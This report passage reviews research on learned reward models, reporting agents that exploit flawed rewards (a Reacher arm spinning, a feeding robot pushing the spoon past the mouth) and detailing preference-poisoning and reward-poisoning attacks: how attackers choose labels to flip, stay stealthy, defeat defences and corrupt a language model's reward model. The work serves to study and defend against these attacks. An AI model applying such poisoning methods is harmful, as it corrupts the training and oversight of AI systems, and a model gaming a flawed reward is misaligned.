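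Besides Reacher and HalfCheetah, they used two simulated care tasks, in which a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The first three rows of their results are averages over three training runs. As a check, they used the learned reward to score both the agent trained on it and an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task and number of comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return, own agent | True return, true-reward agent | Learned reward's score, own agent | Learned reward's score, true-reward agent |
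|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding, 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching, 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 780 | 97.1% | 1,627 | 3,447 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| HalfCheetah, 52,326 | 99.7% | 1,237 | 3,447 | 191 | 816 |

In the first four rows, the learned reward scored the bad agent trained on it above the agent trained on the true reward, so the reward model was at fault. In the last row, it correctly scored the true-reward agent higher, so training had failed to find behaviour that the reward model would have rewarded more. This check shows whether the reward model or the training caused a low return, which the return alone does not show, and it takes only a few extra runs of two agents that the experimenter already has.

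The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. Reacher's true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but in the recorded runs high reward correlated slightly with fast joints. The reward model learned to give slightly more reward for speed, which barely affected its accuracy because no recorded arm moved very fast. The agent then spun far faster than any arm in the data. Tien and colleagues use the term causal confusion for a model rewarding something that merely accompanied success.

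In most recorded runs of the feeding robot, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so ranking runs by how far back the spoon was gave the same order as ranking them by how close it was to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further back, and its agent pushed the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

On Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal on Reacher but not on feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading input. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the agent trained on its reward succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything relevant. An agent trained on the true reward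 succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

Wrong labels made accuracy a worse guide to return. With B-Pref's Stoc and Skip teachers, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, but the agents did far worse. EPIC distances measured on the labelled runs were also misleading. On the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that the model trained on Stoc labels was closer to the true reward on those runs than the model trained on error-free labels (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the agents' runs (0.164 against 0.130).

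### Why high accuracy is no guarantee

The general reason, according to Skalse and colleagues, is that a test set can show only that a reward model is accurate on similar data, and an agent that maximises the reward produces different data.

Suppose a reward model is right about every clip except those that show one bad behaviour, which appears in 1 clip out of 10,000. About 2 in 10,000 random pairs include such a clip, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.98%. If the model gives that behaviour the highest reward, a successful agent will do nothing else. Raising the required accuracy doesn't solve this, because a rarer behaviour could cause the same problem. A guarantee needs both a small error and a minimum frequency for everything an agent might do. The factor $K$ in EPIC's bound expresses the same condition. The less often the sample contains what the agent ends up doing, the smaller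 the distance has to be.

Some researchers now rely on rankings alone. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's rankings with a person's. If there are no ties, it equals twice the pair accuracy minus 1, so the Reacher model's 96.6% would become 0.93. The coefficient has helped people adjust hand-written rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated Moon landing. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when their designers had seen the coefficient, and 20% when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five members, but the result makes sense, since the reward used eight relevant quantities and so had little room to depend on a spurious one.

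Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Each label's loss then lies between 0 and 2, so a flipped label on an obvious pair can't dominate training. On Reacher and Hopper, these models did at least as well as models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Their reliability is still limited by the range of behaviour in their comparisons.

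*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates rewards only by the coefficient, because training agents on its tasks takes too many resources. It argues that the coefficient checks how a reward ranks all the test runs, while an agent's return reflects only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. This is an advantage if the agent's circumstances may change, as in the example of A, B and C, but the test runs must be sufficiently numerous and diverse, as the paper itself says. Tien and colleagues had runs at every level of skill from random to expert, but none of an arm spinning at full speed.

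Accuracy alone can therefore show that a reward model has failed, but not that it is safe to train on. This also helps anyone who tampers with labels, since a corrupted model may keep its accuracy. Where training many agents is impractical, training even one and adding its runs to the test comparisons would cover the behaviour that the reward model encourages. On Reacher, a single comparison between the spinning arm and one that reaches the target would have exposed the error.

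## Flipping labels on purpose: the preference poisoning study in MuJoCo and Atari

Most of the wrong labels in the tests so far were random or followed a formula, and nobody stood to gain from them. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate mislabeling. They asked how many labels an attacker would have to change to make a reward model rank a chosen outcome higher or lower. They tested this on MuJoCo robots, Atari games, product recommendations and a language model. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

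The researchers describe the robot and game experiments as "value alignment for control". Control is the engineering term for choosing a machine's actions from moment to moment, and value alignment means getting the machine to act as people want. One example they give of a failure is a self-driving car that makes its passengers fear for their lives. The experiments have much lower stakes and involve no human values. A simulated teacher labels every pair without mistakes using the true reward, which on Hopper is mostly forward speed.

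### What the attacker can do

The attacker can change the labels on some comparisons but can't change the clips, add new pairs or interfere with the training program. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a later theoretical study of label flipping on language models, these limits make the attack harder than one that inserts new data, partly because the effect of a single flip on the trained system is hard to predict.

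Developers often collect preference labels over the internet from people they never meet, so an attacker has several ways to tamper with them. Wu and colleagues mention signing up as a labeller on a crowdwork site, bribing existing labellers, creating fake accounts, and infecting users' devices with software that answers for them. Because all of these take money or effort, the study caps the share of labels the attacker can change. This cap, called the poisoning budget, ranged from 1% to 10%.

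Each attack tries to either raise a target clip in the reward model's ranking (promotion) or lower it (demotion). To choose the targets, the researchers ranked the clips with a reward model trained on correct labels, then took the last clip for promotion and the first for demotion. They considered these the hardest cases, since the target has to move through the whole ranking.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows every pair and every label but not the reward model's random starting weights, which differ between training runs. The researchers also tested attackers who did not know the size of the network or who could see only part of the data.

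Flipped labels are hard to catch because there is usually no correct answer to check a preference against. If a labeller prefers an odd clip, the developer can't prove that the answer is dishonest. Wu and colleagues treat an attack as stealthy if the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't fall much. They argue that even a fall of more than 10 points might not arouse suspicion, because people disagree so often.

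### How the experiments were set up

The robot tasks were Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d, and the games were Pong, Breakout and Qbert. For the robots, the researchers recorded clips of 30 timesteps from a policy that moved at random. In each pair of clips, they labeled the one with the higher total simulator reward as preferred. They repeated every control experiment five times, collecting new data each time.

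They collected 1,250 pairs of clips per robot task and used training and test sets of equal size. If each set had 1,250 pairs, which seems the likelier reading, the attacker could change the following numbers of labels:

| Poisoning budget | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12 |
| 5% | 62 |
| 10% | 125 |

If the 1,250 pairs covered both sets, the numbers would be halved. Either way, one labeller working at the speed of the 2017 contractors could produce even the largest number of labels in about ten minutes.

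The clips come from a random policy, which limits what the experiments can show. On Hopper, each 30-step clip lasts 0.24 seconds and shows the robot twitching. The worst clip is only slightly worse than the rest, and the best is nothing like competent hopping. The experiments therefore show whether an attacker can reorder clips of unskilled behaviour, but not whether an attacker can promote dangerous behaviour or demote skilled behaviour.

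### Choosing which labels to flip

The study compares two families of attack. Gradient-based attacks treat each label as a number that can vary slightly, estimate how changing it would affect the target's score under the trained reward model, and flip the labels with the largest effect. The goal is to raise the target's score relative to the average clip, because the target's rank doesn't change smoothly enough to optimize directly. The calculation becomes very slow for large inputs such as images.

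Rank-by-distance attacks use a simpler rule. To promote a target, the attacker flips the labels on pairs in which the losing clip resembles it, and to demote a target, the attacker flips those in which the winning clip does. The researchers measured resemblance by comparing raw observations and actions, the reward model's scores, or the reward network's compressed summaries of the clips.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, flipping a label always shifts the gradient for its pair by exactly 1, as in the earlier example, where it went from 0.27 in one direction to 0.73 in the other. Flips therefore differ only in which clips they raise and lower, which helps to explain why the choice of pair matters so much. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* builds its theory on a similar fact about a method that trains a language model's policy directly on preference labels.

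### What a success rate of 50% means

Wu and colleagues report a success rate for each attack, which is easy to misread as the share of attempts that worked. Their objective for promoting a single target is to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat R(c) \ge \hat R(x_i)\big]$$

where $c$ is the target, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the clips it competes with, $\hat R$ is the poisoned reward model's score, and the term in the sum is 1 if the target scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. This is the share of clips that the target matches or beats. Demotion reverses the inequality.

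On this definition, a promotion attack with a 50% success rate has moved the lowest-ranked clip to the middle of the ranking, rather than making it the favourite in half of the runs. Two details support this reading. In the proof that accompanies the objective, the researchers call the same quantity the attack success rate. Their results also include averages of just over 50% across five runs. If each run simply succeeded or failed, the nearest possible averages would be 40% and 60%.

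An attacker can calculate this share only for clips that are already in the data, but would like it to hold for new clips as well. The researchers proved that it does, within an error of $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$, once the number of clips exceeds

$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the family of reward functions. For a linear reward with ten features, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula asks for about 700,000 clips. The robot experiments had a few thousand at most, and their reward models were neural networks, for which $d$ would be far larger. The theorem shows that the attacker's objective makes sense in principle, but it gives no guarantee for these experiments.

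### Results on the robots and the games

The table gives the clearest figures for the best attack in each setting.

| Task | Goal | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Promotion | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper | Promotion | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher | Promotion | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Walker2d | Promotion | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | Promotion | 5% | Nearly 50% |
| Hopper | Demotion | 1% | Nearly 100% |

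On Hopper, flipping 125 labels moved the worst clip above about nine tenths of the others. On Reacher and Walker2d, the same number of flips moved the worst clip only to the middle of the ranking. The reward model had the same design and the same amount of data on all three robots, so the difference must come from the tasks and the clips. Wu and colleagues concluded that a reward model's vulnerability depends heavily on its dataset, but they didn't identify which properties of the Hopper data made it so easy to corrupt.

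The study describes the attack's success rate as markedly lower on Atari than on MuJoCo. This is clearly true compared with Hopper, but less clear for the other two robots, where even a 10% budget achieved little more than a 5% budget did on the Atari games.

Demoting a clip was somewhat easier than promoting one on the robots. The most striking result in the control experiments was on Hopper, where changing about 12 labels sent the top-ranked clip almost to the bottom. This result also needs the most caution because the clips were random. The model had no examples of good hopping, so its top-ranked clip was a robot that happened to twitch in a favourable direction, and a few labels may have been all that kept it on top.

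Flipping labels at random had little effect. In the first version of the study, posted in February 2024, Wu and colleagues include this comparison for MuJoCo and conclude that reward learning is "quite robust to random label flips". The revised version omits the comparison, though it matters for the argument because it shows that the damage comes from which labels are flipped, and that the number of wrong labels alone would not cause it.

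Gradient-based attacks promoted targets best on all three robots, but rank-by-distance attacks did about as well at budgets of up to 5%. On Atari, the two kinds of attack promoted targets about equally well, and rank-by-distance attacks were better at demotion in nearly all cases. The gradient calculation had to use a 20-number summary of each image. One attempt to avoid this shortcut took about 12 hours for a single attack.

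No single measure of resemblance worked best on all the games. Comparing raw pixels was the worst choice on Breakout and the best on Qbert, while all three measures did about equally well on Pong. An attacker using only one method would therefore look harmless on some games and dangerous on others, and a developer who tests a system against only one attack could misjudge how vulnerable it is. This is one of Wu and colleagues' main conclusions.

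Further tests showed that the attacks need little inside information. On the robots, an attacker who prepared the attack on a network with 16 units in its middle layer did nearly as well against the real network, which had 32. This is a mild test, because both networks were small and of the same type. Attackers who could see only part of the data did worse, but their success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. Promoting or demoting a group of five clips worked about as well as promoting or demoting one.

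The simple attack may be the more worrying one in practice. It needs no access to the reward model when it compares raw clips, and Wu and colleagues note that labellers could be attackers. A dishonest labeller could apply a rough version by eye, choosing any clip that looks like the target.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

The attacks had little effect on the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, especially at budgets of 1% to 5%, even though the researchers had not designed them to be stealthy. A simple calculation shows why targeted attacks are inherently stealthy.

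Suppose the losing clip closely resembles the target in 25 of the 1,250 training pairs. An attacker with a 5% budget can flip all 25 labels and still have 37 flips left. Every label involving such a clip then marks it as the winner. If the attacker spread the same 62 flips at random, only about one of the 25 labels would change, and the other 24 would outweigh it.

In a test set of the same kind, about 2% of the pairs would include a clip like the target, so a model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still be 98% accurate. The attacker here deliberately produces a result that Tien and colleagues saw happen by accident, in which a reward model has high accuracy but trains a bad agent.

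A real developer would probably notice even less than the experiments suggest. Developers usually hold back some of their collected labels as a test set. If an attacker has tampered with labels throughout the collection, some test labels will be wrong in the same way, and the corrupted model's agreement with them will count as correct.

The loss function may also make the attack easier. Wu and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry rule, under which a wrong label on an obvious pair has a large effect on the model. Promotion relies on such pairs, because a clip near the bottom of the ranking loses most of its comparisons by a wide margin. The 2017 experiments allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which would weaken this effect. Wu and colleagues did not include this allowance among the defences they tested, although it is easy to add.

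### Defences

The researchers tried defences that others had developed against data poisoning in classification, where a model learns to sort inputs into categories. The next table shows how three of them performed in the control experiments.

| Defence | Idea | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Remove pairs whose internal representation in the network looks unusual, then train again | Little effect in most cases | Generally ineffective |
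| High-loss removal | Train once, remove the pairs that the model fits worst, then train again | Little effect in most cases | Usually close to ALIBI |
| ALIBI | Add random noise to the labels so that no label has much influence | Clearly helped on Hopper and Walker2d, but not on Reacher | The most effective of the three, but its benefit was limited |

A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, is designed to select a clean subset of the data. The researchers do not single it out when discussing the control results, and they concluded that no defence was consistently effective. When the attacker could change 10% of the labels, attacks on the robots remained fairly successful against every defence.

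Outlier removal has difficulty with flipped labels because the attacker changes only the labels. The clips are still ordinary recordings, and a pair in which one twitching robot is preferred to another doesn't look unusual.

High-loss removal works if the wrong labels have high loss. The researchers removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had changed, so against 125 flipped labels they discarded about 188 pairs, or 15% of the data. This gave the defender an advantage, since a real developer would not know how many labels the attacker had flipped. The defense still failed in most of the robot tests. It may have failed because, when an attacker flips every label in a group of similar pairs, such as the 25 in the example, the flipped labels agree with one another, so the model learns them easily and their loss is low. RIME, the filter for noisy labels, failed on clustered errors for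 much the same reason.

ALIBI comes from research on privacy. A training method has label differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's label changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An observer then can't infer much about anyone's label from the trained model. The limit also makes poisoning harder, because a label that barely affects the result is of little use to an attacker. ALIBI adds noise to every label, then uses the model's predictions to estimate the original label.

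The formal guarantee weakens quickly as the number of flipped labels grows, because changing $k$ labels can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 2.7 for one label but about 163,000 for 12, which is practically no protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit for 12 labels is only 3.3. However, the simplest way to get that much privacy is to reverse labels at random until only 52.5% of them are still correct, and a reward model would learn very slowly from such data.

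The privacy guarantee is therefore unlikely to explain ALIBI's success on Hopper and Walker2d. More likely, noisy labels stop the network from fitting each label closely. The researchers trained their robot reward models for 2,000 passes over the data, which gives a network ample opportunity to memorise a dozen false labels.

The defence tests also have a weakness that favours the defences. For the neural-network reward models, Wu and colleagues used only the rank-by-distance attack on raw inputs, which they described as the most effective. But in their own results, gradient-based attacks were stronger on the robots at higher budgets, and the raw-input version was the weakest of the rank-by-distance attacks on Breakout. ALIBI may therefore do worse against the best attack in each setting. Wu and colleagues also didn't adapt the attacks to get around the defences, as a determined attacker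 would.

In these experiments, every label the attacker left alone was correct. Real preference data would also contain honest mistakes and disagreements, which would make flipped labels harder to spot and defend against. A defence that fails here is therefore unlikely to work on human labels.

### Many labellers and majority votes

Since no defence reliably cleaned up the data after it was collected, Wu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit many labellers, give each a small share of the work, and have several label the same pair so that the majority decides. They give the example of the public dataset behind their language-model experiments, which has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 labellers. Four malicious labellers would control nearly 6% of it.

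The table shows how much a majority vote helps when 4 of 70 labellers are malicious and the developer assigns people to pairs at random. It lists how often the malicious labellers would form a majority on their own.

| Labels per pair | Pairs with a malicious majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.07% |

Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority cuts the share of pairs that attackers decide by a factor of almost eight, if the honest labellers agree. If two honest labellers disagree about a pair, one malicious vote decides it. About 16% of pairs would have exactly one malicious labeller among the three. If honest labellers disagreed a quarter of the time, the attackers would decide another 3.9% of pairs this way, for a total of 4.6%. Voting therefore works well for clear comparisons but gives contested ones almost no protection. It also triples the cost of each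 pair, so a fixed budget would buy only a third as many.

Even without voting, four malicious labellers are a weaker threat than the attacker in the experiments, who searches the whole dataset and flips the 5% of labels that most help the attack. Labellers can mislabel only the pairs they receive. If the developer assigns pairs at random, four people in 70 would see only one or two of the 25 pairs that resemble the target, and honest labellers would answer the rest.

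Under the Bradley-Terry model from the beginning of the report, if 4 in every 70 labels are wrong on a certain kind of pair, the best-fitting difference in total reward is ln(66/4), or 2.8, in the correct direction. The attackers shrink the gap but don't reverse the ranking. This is not guaranteed, because a small network with few examples may not find the best fit. But the flips that did so much damage on Hopper would require access to the stored labels or control over many accounts. Majority voting would not stop someone who can edit the labels after the votes are in.

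If labellers instead chose which pairs to answer, the real threat would be much closer to the one in the experiments, because four people could look for clips like the target and skip the others.

Another option is to track who gave each label. Hosseini and colleagues assign each labeller a trust value, which, unlike voting, doesn't require several people to label the same pair. Their method is designed for people who are consistently wrong. In simulations with one bad labeller in four, someone who reversed every answer received a strongly negative trust value, but someone who reversed only a quarter or half of their answers received a value near zero or slightly above it. A poisoner of the kind Wu and colleagues describe would probably earn nearly full trust, because they would lie only about clips resembling the target, perhaps 2% of all pairs.

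### No agent trained on the poisoned reward models

Wu and colleagues checked the effect of training on a poisoned reward model only for the language model, not for agents in MuJoCo or Atari. The MuJoCo and Atari results therefore show that an attacker can change a ranking of recorded clips, but not whether a robot or game-playing agent would behave differently.

The effect on the agent's behaviour could be smaller than the success rates imply. An agent looks for the highest reward it can find. If an attack lifts the worst Hopper clip to the middle of the ranking, half of the clips still score higher, and the agent has no reason to copy the target. Even if the target outranked 90% of 2,500 clips, about 250 would still score above it. In the 2017 method, the agent also keeps producing new clips for people to label, so honest labels on later behaviour could correct an early distortion, but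 only if the attacker couldn't tamper with the new labels too.

The effect could also be larger, because the flipped labels train the network to reward whatever distinguishes the target clip, and an agent may push that feature far beyond anything in the data. Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm did this when its reward model had learned to give slightly higher reward for fast joint movement. If the worst Hopper clip shows the torso tipping backwards, a modest false reward for tipping could train a robot to throw itself on its back, even though the clip itself never reached the top of the ranking.

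Other studies have trained agents on deliberately damaging labels, though without a particular target. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used versions of HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper in PyBullet, a physics simulator whose tasks are generally harder than MuJoCo's. In one test, a program reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in true reward, where a wrong label does the most harm. The study compared ordinary training with its own method, R³M, which limits how much a surprising label can influence the reward model.

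R³M adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the predicted reward difference for each label and charges a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for using it. If $d_i$ is the predicted reward of the clip marked as better minus that of the other, the cheapest correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - d_i,\; 0\right\}$$

If the model's probability for a label is below $1-\lambda$, the correction raises it to $1-\lambda$. A label's pull is 1 minus its probability, so the correction caps the pull at $\lambda$. Without the correction, a flipped label on an obvious pair has a pull of almost 1.

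The next table shows the agents' true return as a share of the return of an agent trained with the true reward. Each figure averages ten runs. The shares of flipped labels come from applying the study's formula to a batch of 64 pairs.

| Task | Method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
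| Ant | Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Agents in HalfCheetah and Ant still performed well when the program flipped about 6% of labels, even though it had picked the clearest pairs. At 25% they learned almost nothing, and R³M helped little. Hopper agents did badly throughout, but they also did badly with other kinds of error, and the study has no error-free run for comparison, so the flips may not be the cause. The reported figures are somewhat optimistic because Bukharin and colleagues chose the best policy from each setting by its true return, which a developer without a true reward could not do.

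These results suggest that flipping 5% of the labels is too little to ruin an agent on an easy running task if the flips are spread over all kinds of clear pairs. The Hopper attack by Wu and colleagues flipped at most 5% of the labels and still raised its target above most other clips, because it concentrated the flips on one kind of clip. The two experiments measure different kinds of harm, so one can't substitute for the other.

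Hosseini and colleagues trained agents on preferences from four simulated labellers, one of which judged every pair by the reverse of the true reward. Each labelled a separate set of pairs, so voting could not identify the adversary. PEBBLE, which treats all labellers alike, saw its performance collapse on tasks such as sweeping an object into a hole, whereas the researchers' trust-based method still learned strong policies. The attack was untargeted and covered a quarter of the labels, well above the largest budget in the poisoning study.

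A proper test of promotion in control would need to measure how often the agent performs the promoted behaviour, as well as its true return, and compare it with an agent trained on honest labels. Suppose an attacker wanted a walking robot to drag one foot. An agent trained on the poisoned reward model might learn to do so and still walk at nearly full speed, so its return would stay high even though the attack had worked. Another agent might fall over on every attempt without dragging its foot, in which case the attack would have lowered the return without producing the behaviour the attacker wanted.

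## Why attack studies use control tasks, and how far the results carry over

Wu and colleagues never trained a robot or game-playing agent on their poisoned reward models, although being able to score such an agent is one of the main reasons to use these tasks. Researchers who study other attacks have made more use of this. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a separate group, summarises 24 studies, most of them about attacks. Sixteen of the 24 tested on Atari, MuJoCo or other tasks from the Gym library, and only one on text generation. The survey covers deep reinforcement learning, so it leaves out most attacks on chatbots and probably overstates how common control tasks are in attack research as a whole.

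### What control tasks offer an attacker's experiment

The most obvious advantage of control tasks is that experiments on them take few resources. A simulator can label any number of clips for free, and a reward model for Hopper can be tiny, so Wu and colleagues could run every control experiment five times. Their language-model experiment fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and needed so much computing that they ran it only once.

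The compute required also limited the experiments. Gradient-based attacks were impractical on a model of that size, as was Meta-Sift, a defence that trains the model repeatedly. Only the settings that needed less compute allowed a comparison between the two families of attack.

Control tasks also let researchers compare attacks on small and large inputs. Gradient-based attacks did better than the simpler rank-by-distance attacks on MuJoCo's robots, which have small inputs, but not on Atari's images. Text is closer to Atari in input size, and rank-by-distance attacks were enough on text too.

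With the true reward, an experimenter can count exactly how many labels are wrong, which nobody can do for a dataset labelled by people. The experimenter can also measure an attack's damage as the return that the agent loses. Wu and colleagues used the true reward only to count wrong labels, but researchers who attack the reward signal itself rely on it to measure damage.

### Attacks on the reward signal

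In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) study an attacker who sees the agent's observation, action and reward at each training step and may alter the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the physics of the task. The attacker can alter only a limited share of steps, and there are limits on the size of each change and the total change in an episode.

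Their most damaging attack on Hopper starts from a randomly generated policy. Whenever the agent does something close to what that policy would do, the attacker subtracts 25 points from the reward. The agent learns to avoid those actions, some of which it needs for hopping. The attacker then rarely has to change the reward, so the share of altered steps stays low.

The table shows the results for two learning algorithms, alongside those of a cruder attack that alters the reward at random steps. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and each figure is the average of ten runs. The researchers scored each run by the best policy the agent reached during training, which if anything understates the damage.

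| Steps altered | TD3, random steps | TD3, chosen actions | SAC, random steps | SAC, chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,502 | 3,502 | 3,496 | 3,496 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,414 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 3,355 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 3,492 | 55 |

A return of 159 or less is far below what a motionless Hopper earns, so the robot must usually fall soon after it starts. The SAC agents at 1% varied widely between runs, so a single run could easily have made the attack look harmless or devastating.

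Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that other researchers had used to test defences, which reverses the sign of the true reward. With 1% of steps altered, Hopper agents still scored 3,157 with TD3 and 3,521 with SAC. The attack was hardly more effective than altering random steps, so surviving it is little evidence that a defence works. Wu and colleagues likewise found that flipping random preference labels had little effect, while flipping well-chosen ones had a large effect.

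Random changes to the reward did more harm on HalfCheetah, where attacked agents lost 20% of their return with TD3 and 29% with an older algorithm, DDPG. In theory, changes at random steps favour no behaviour, like a constant bonus, because every HalfCheetah episode has the same length. But each change was 42 points, while a good agent earns about 12 per step, so the noise alone may have disrupted learning.

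*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses Atari games to study an attacker who can't change any reward but can deliver it late. The paper assumes that the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs, and can read the agent's memory. The attacker stores recent rewards and chooses which one to deliver at each step. In Pong, the point for a winning shot might arrive a few moves late, and the agent would credit whatever it was doing when the point arrived.

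Sarkar and colleagues tested reward delays on Pong and Breakout with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. When the aim was only to make the agent play badly, even crude delays reduced it to nearly random play, according to the survey. Random label flips are much weaker, probably because a delay attacker can interfere with every reward, whereas a label attacker can change only a few labels. Teaching the agent particular actions was harder, but the survey reports success in 75% of the situations the attacker chose. Secure time stamps, which stop rewards from arriving out of order, did not solve the problem, because the attacker could still drop rewards or delay them all.

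Neither study shows whether an attacker can make a control agent learn a complete behaviour of the attacker's choice. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. Their target behaviours included a HalfCheetah that runs backwards and a pendulum that holds still at a right angle instead of standing upright. They also worked out when such an attack is feasible, meaning that its total cost grows more slowly than the length of training.

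The attacker can limit the total change to the rewards only by leaving them alone whenever the agent does what the attacker wants. The attacker can therefore only make the alternatives look worse. That is simple if each action has its own separate reward. In the models that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study, the reward is a weighted sum of shared features, so a change that makes one action look worse may do the same to the target action. An optimisation program finds the largest lead that any set of weights can give the target action in every situation the target behaviour visits. The task is open to attack if that lead is positive and resistant if it is zero or negative.

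Real control tasks do not have this simple form, so the researchers first trained a network to find features that approximate it. They then used the program to predict whether the attack would work on each of the resulting versions of HalfCheetah, a mountain-climbing car and the pendulum. When it predicted success, the agent learned the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases.

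The same task, such as HalfCheetah, could be vulnerable in one training run and safe in another, because the features that the network found differed between runs. The large gap that Wu and colleagues found between Hopper and the other two robots may likewise depend on how their reward networks represented the clips, as well as on the tasks. The theory's guarantees apply only to the simplified version of the task.

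### How this differs from flipping labels

An attacker who alters rewards can directly change the agent's reward by any amount up to the attack's limit. The Hopper attacker, for example, can subtract 25 points from a step's reward with one change. Flipping a label changes only which of two clips is recorded as better. The flipped label affects the agent through a reward model that also learns from all the honest labels, so how far the predicted rewards move depends on the rest of the data.

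However, one flipped label can affect the agent's rewards many times, because the reward model applies what it learned from that label to every similar situation for as long as the agent trains on it. An attacker who alters the reward signal directly has to act again each time the agent tries the penalised action.

An attacker who changes or delays rewards also needs access to the training system while it runs, whereas one who flips labels may need only an account on a crowdwork site. Their budgets aren't comparable either, because 1% of the steps in the Hopper experiment is 6,000 altered rewards, while 1% of the labels in the poisoning study is about 12. The collapse on Hopper shows how fragile an agent is when its reward is badly wrong in well-chosen places, but not how many flipped labels would make a reward model wrong in those places.

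### The same label attack on a language model

For their language-model experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B into a reward model on a public set of 30,000 comparisons between answers, labeled for which answer is less harmful. They attacked it with the simple method, flipping labels on pairs that contained an answer similar to the target. Flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a 100% success rate both in promotion, which moved the last-ranked answer to the top, and in demotion, which moved the first-ranked answer to the bottom. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed.

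The researchers' explanation is that the dataset draws on a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons contain identical or nearly identical answers. An attacker who flips the labels on those pairs repeatedly trains the reward model to make the same mistake about one kind of answer. Random Hopper clips are rarely this alike, so the effect of a flipped label carries over less well from one clip to another. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the duplicates and repeating the attack.

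The contrast with the control tasks looks larger in percentages than in numbers of labels. The next table gives those numbers, assuming that each Hopper training set had 1,250 pairs. It also includes the study's fourth setting, product recommendations, where the researchers turned Amazon ratings into comparisons.

| Setting | Training pairs | Share flipped | Labels flipped | Success in promotion |
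|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | About 90% |
| Reacher, Walker2d | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | Just over 50% |
| Product recommendations | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 100% |
| Language model | 30,000 | 0.3% | 90 | 100% |

The attack on the language model needed about a thirtieth of the share of the data that the attack on Hopper needed, but about the same number of examples. If the attack works by outvoting the honest labels on one kind of clip or answer, its budget depends mainly on how many of those labels there are, and much less on the size of the rest of the dataset. In that case, a large dataset is no protection by itself, and a developer can learn little from a budget given as a percentage unless their own data are similar.

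The defences did not carry over to the language model. ALIBI, a label-noise defence, had helped on Hopper and Walker2d. It also helped on product recommendations, where, with 10% of labels flipped, it cut promotion from 100% to about 60% and demotion to about 40%. On the language model it had no effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of labels. The other defences that were practical to run there also failed.

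Wu and colleagues also trained a language model on the poisoned reward models, a step missing from their control experiments. They measured how often the trained model gave one randomly chosen target answer. Without an attack, it gave that answer less than 1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Trained model gives the target answer |
|---|---|
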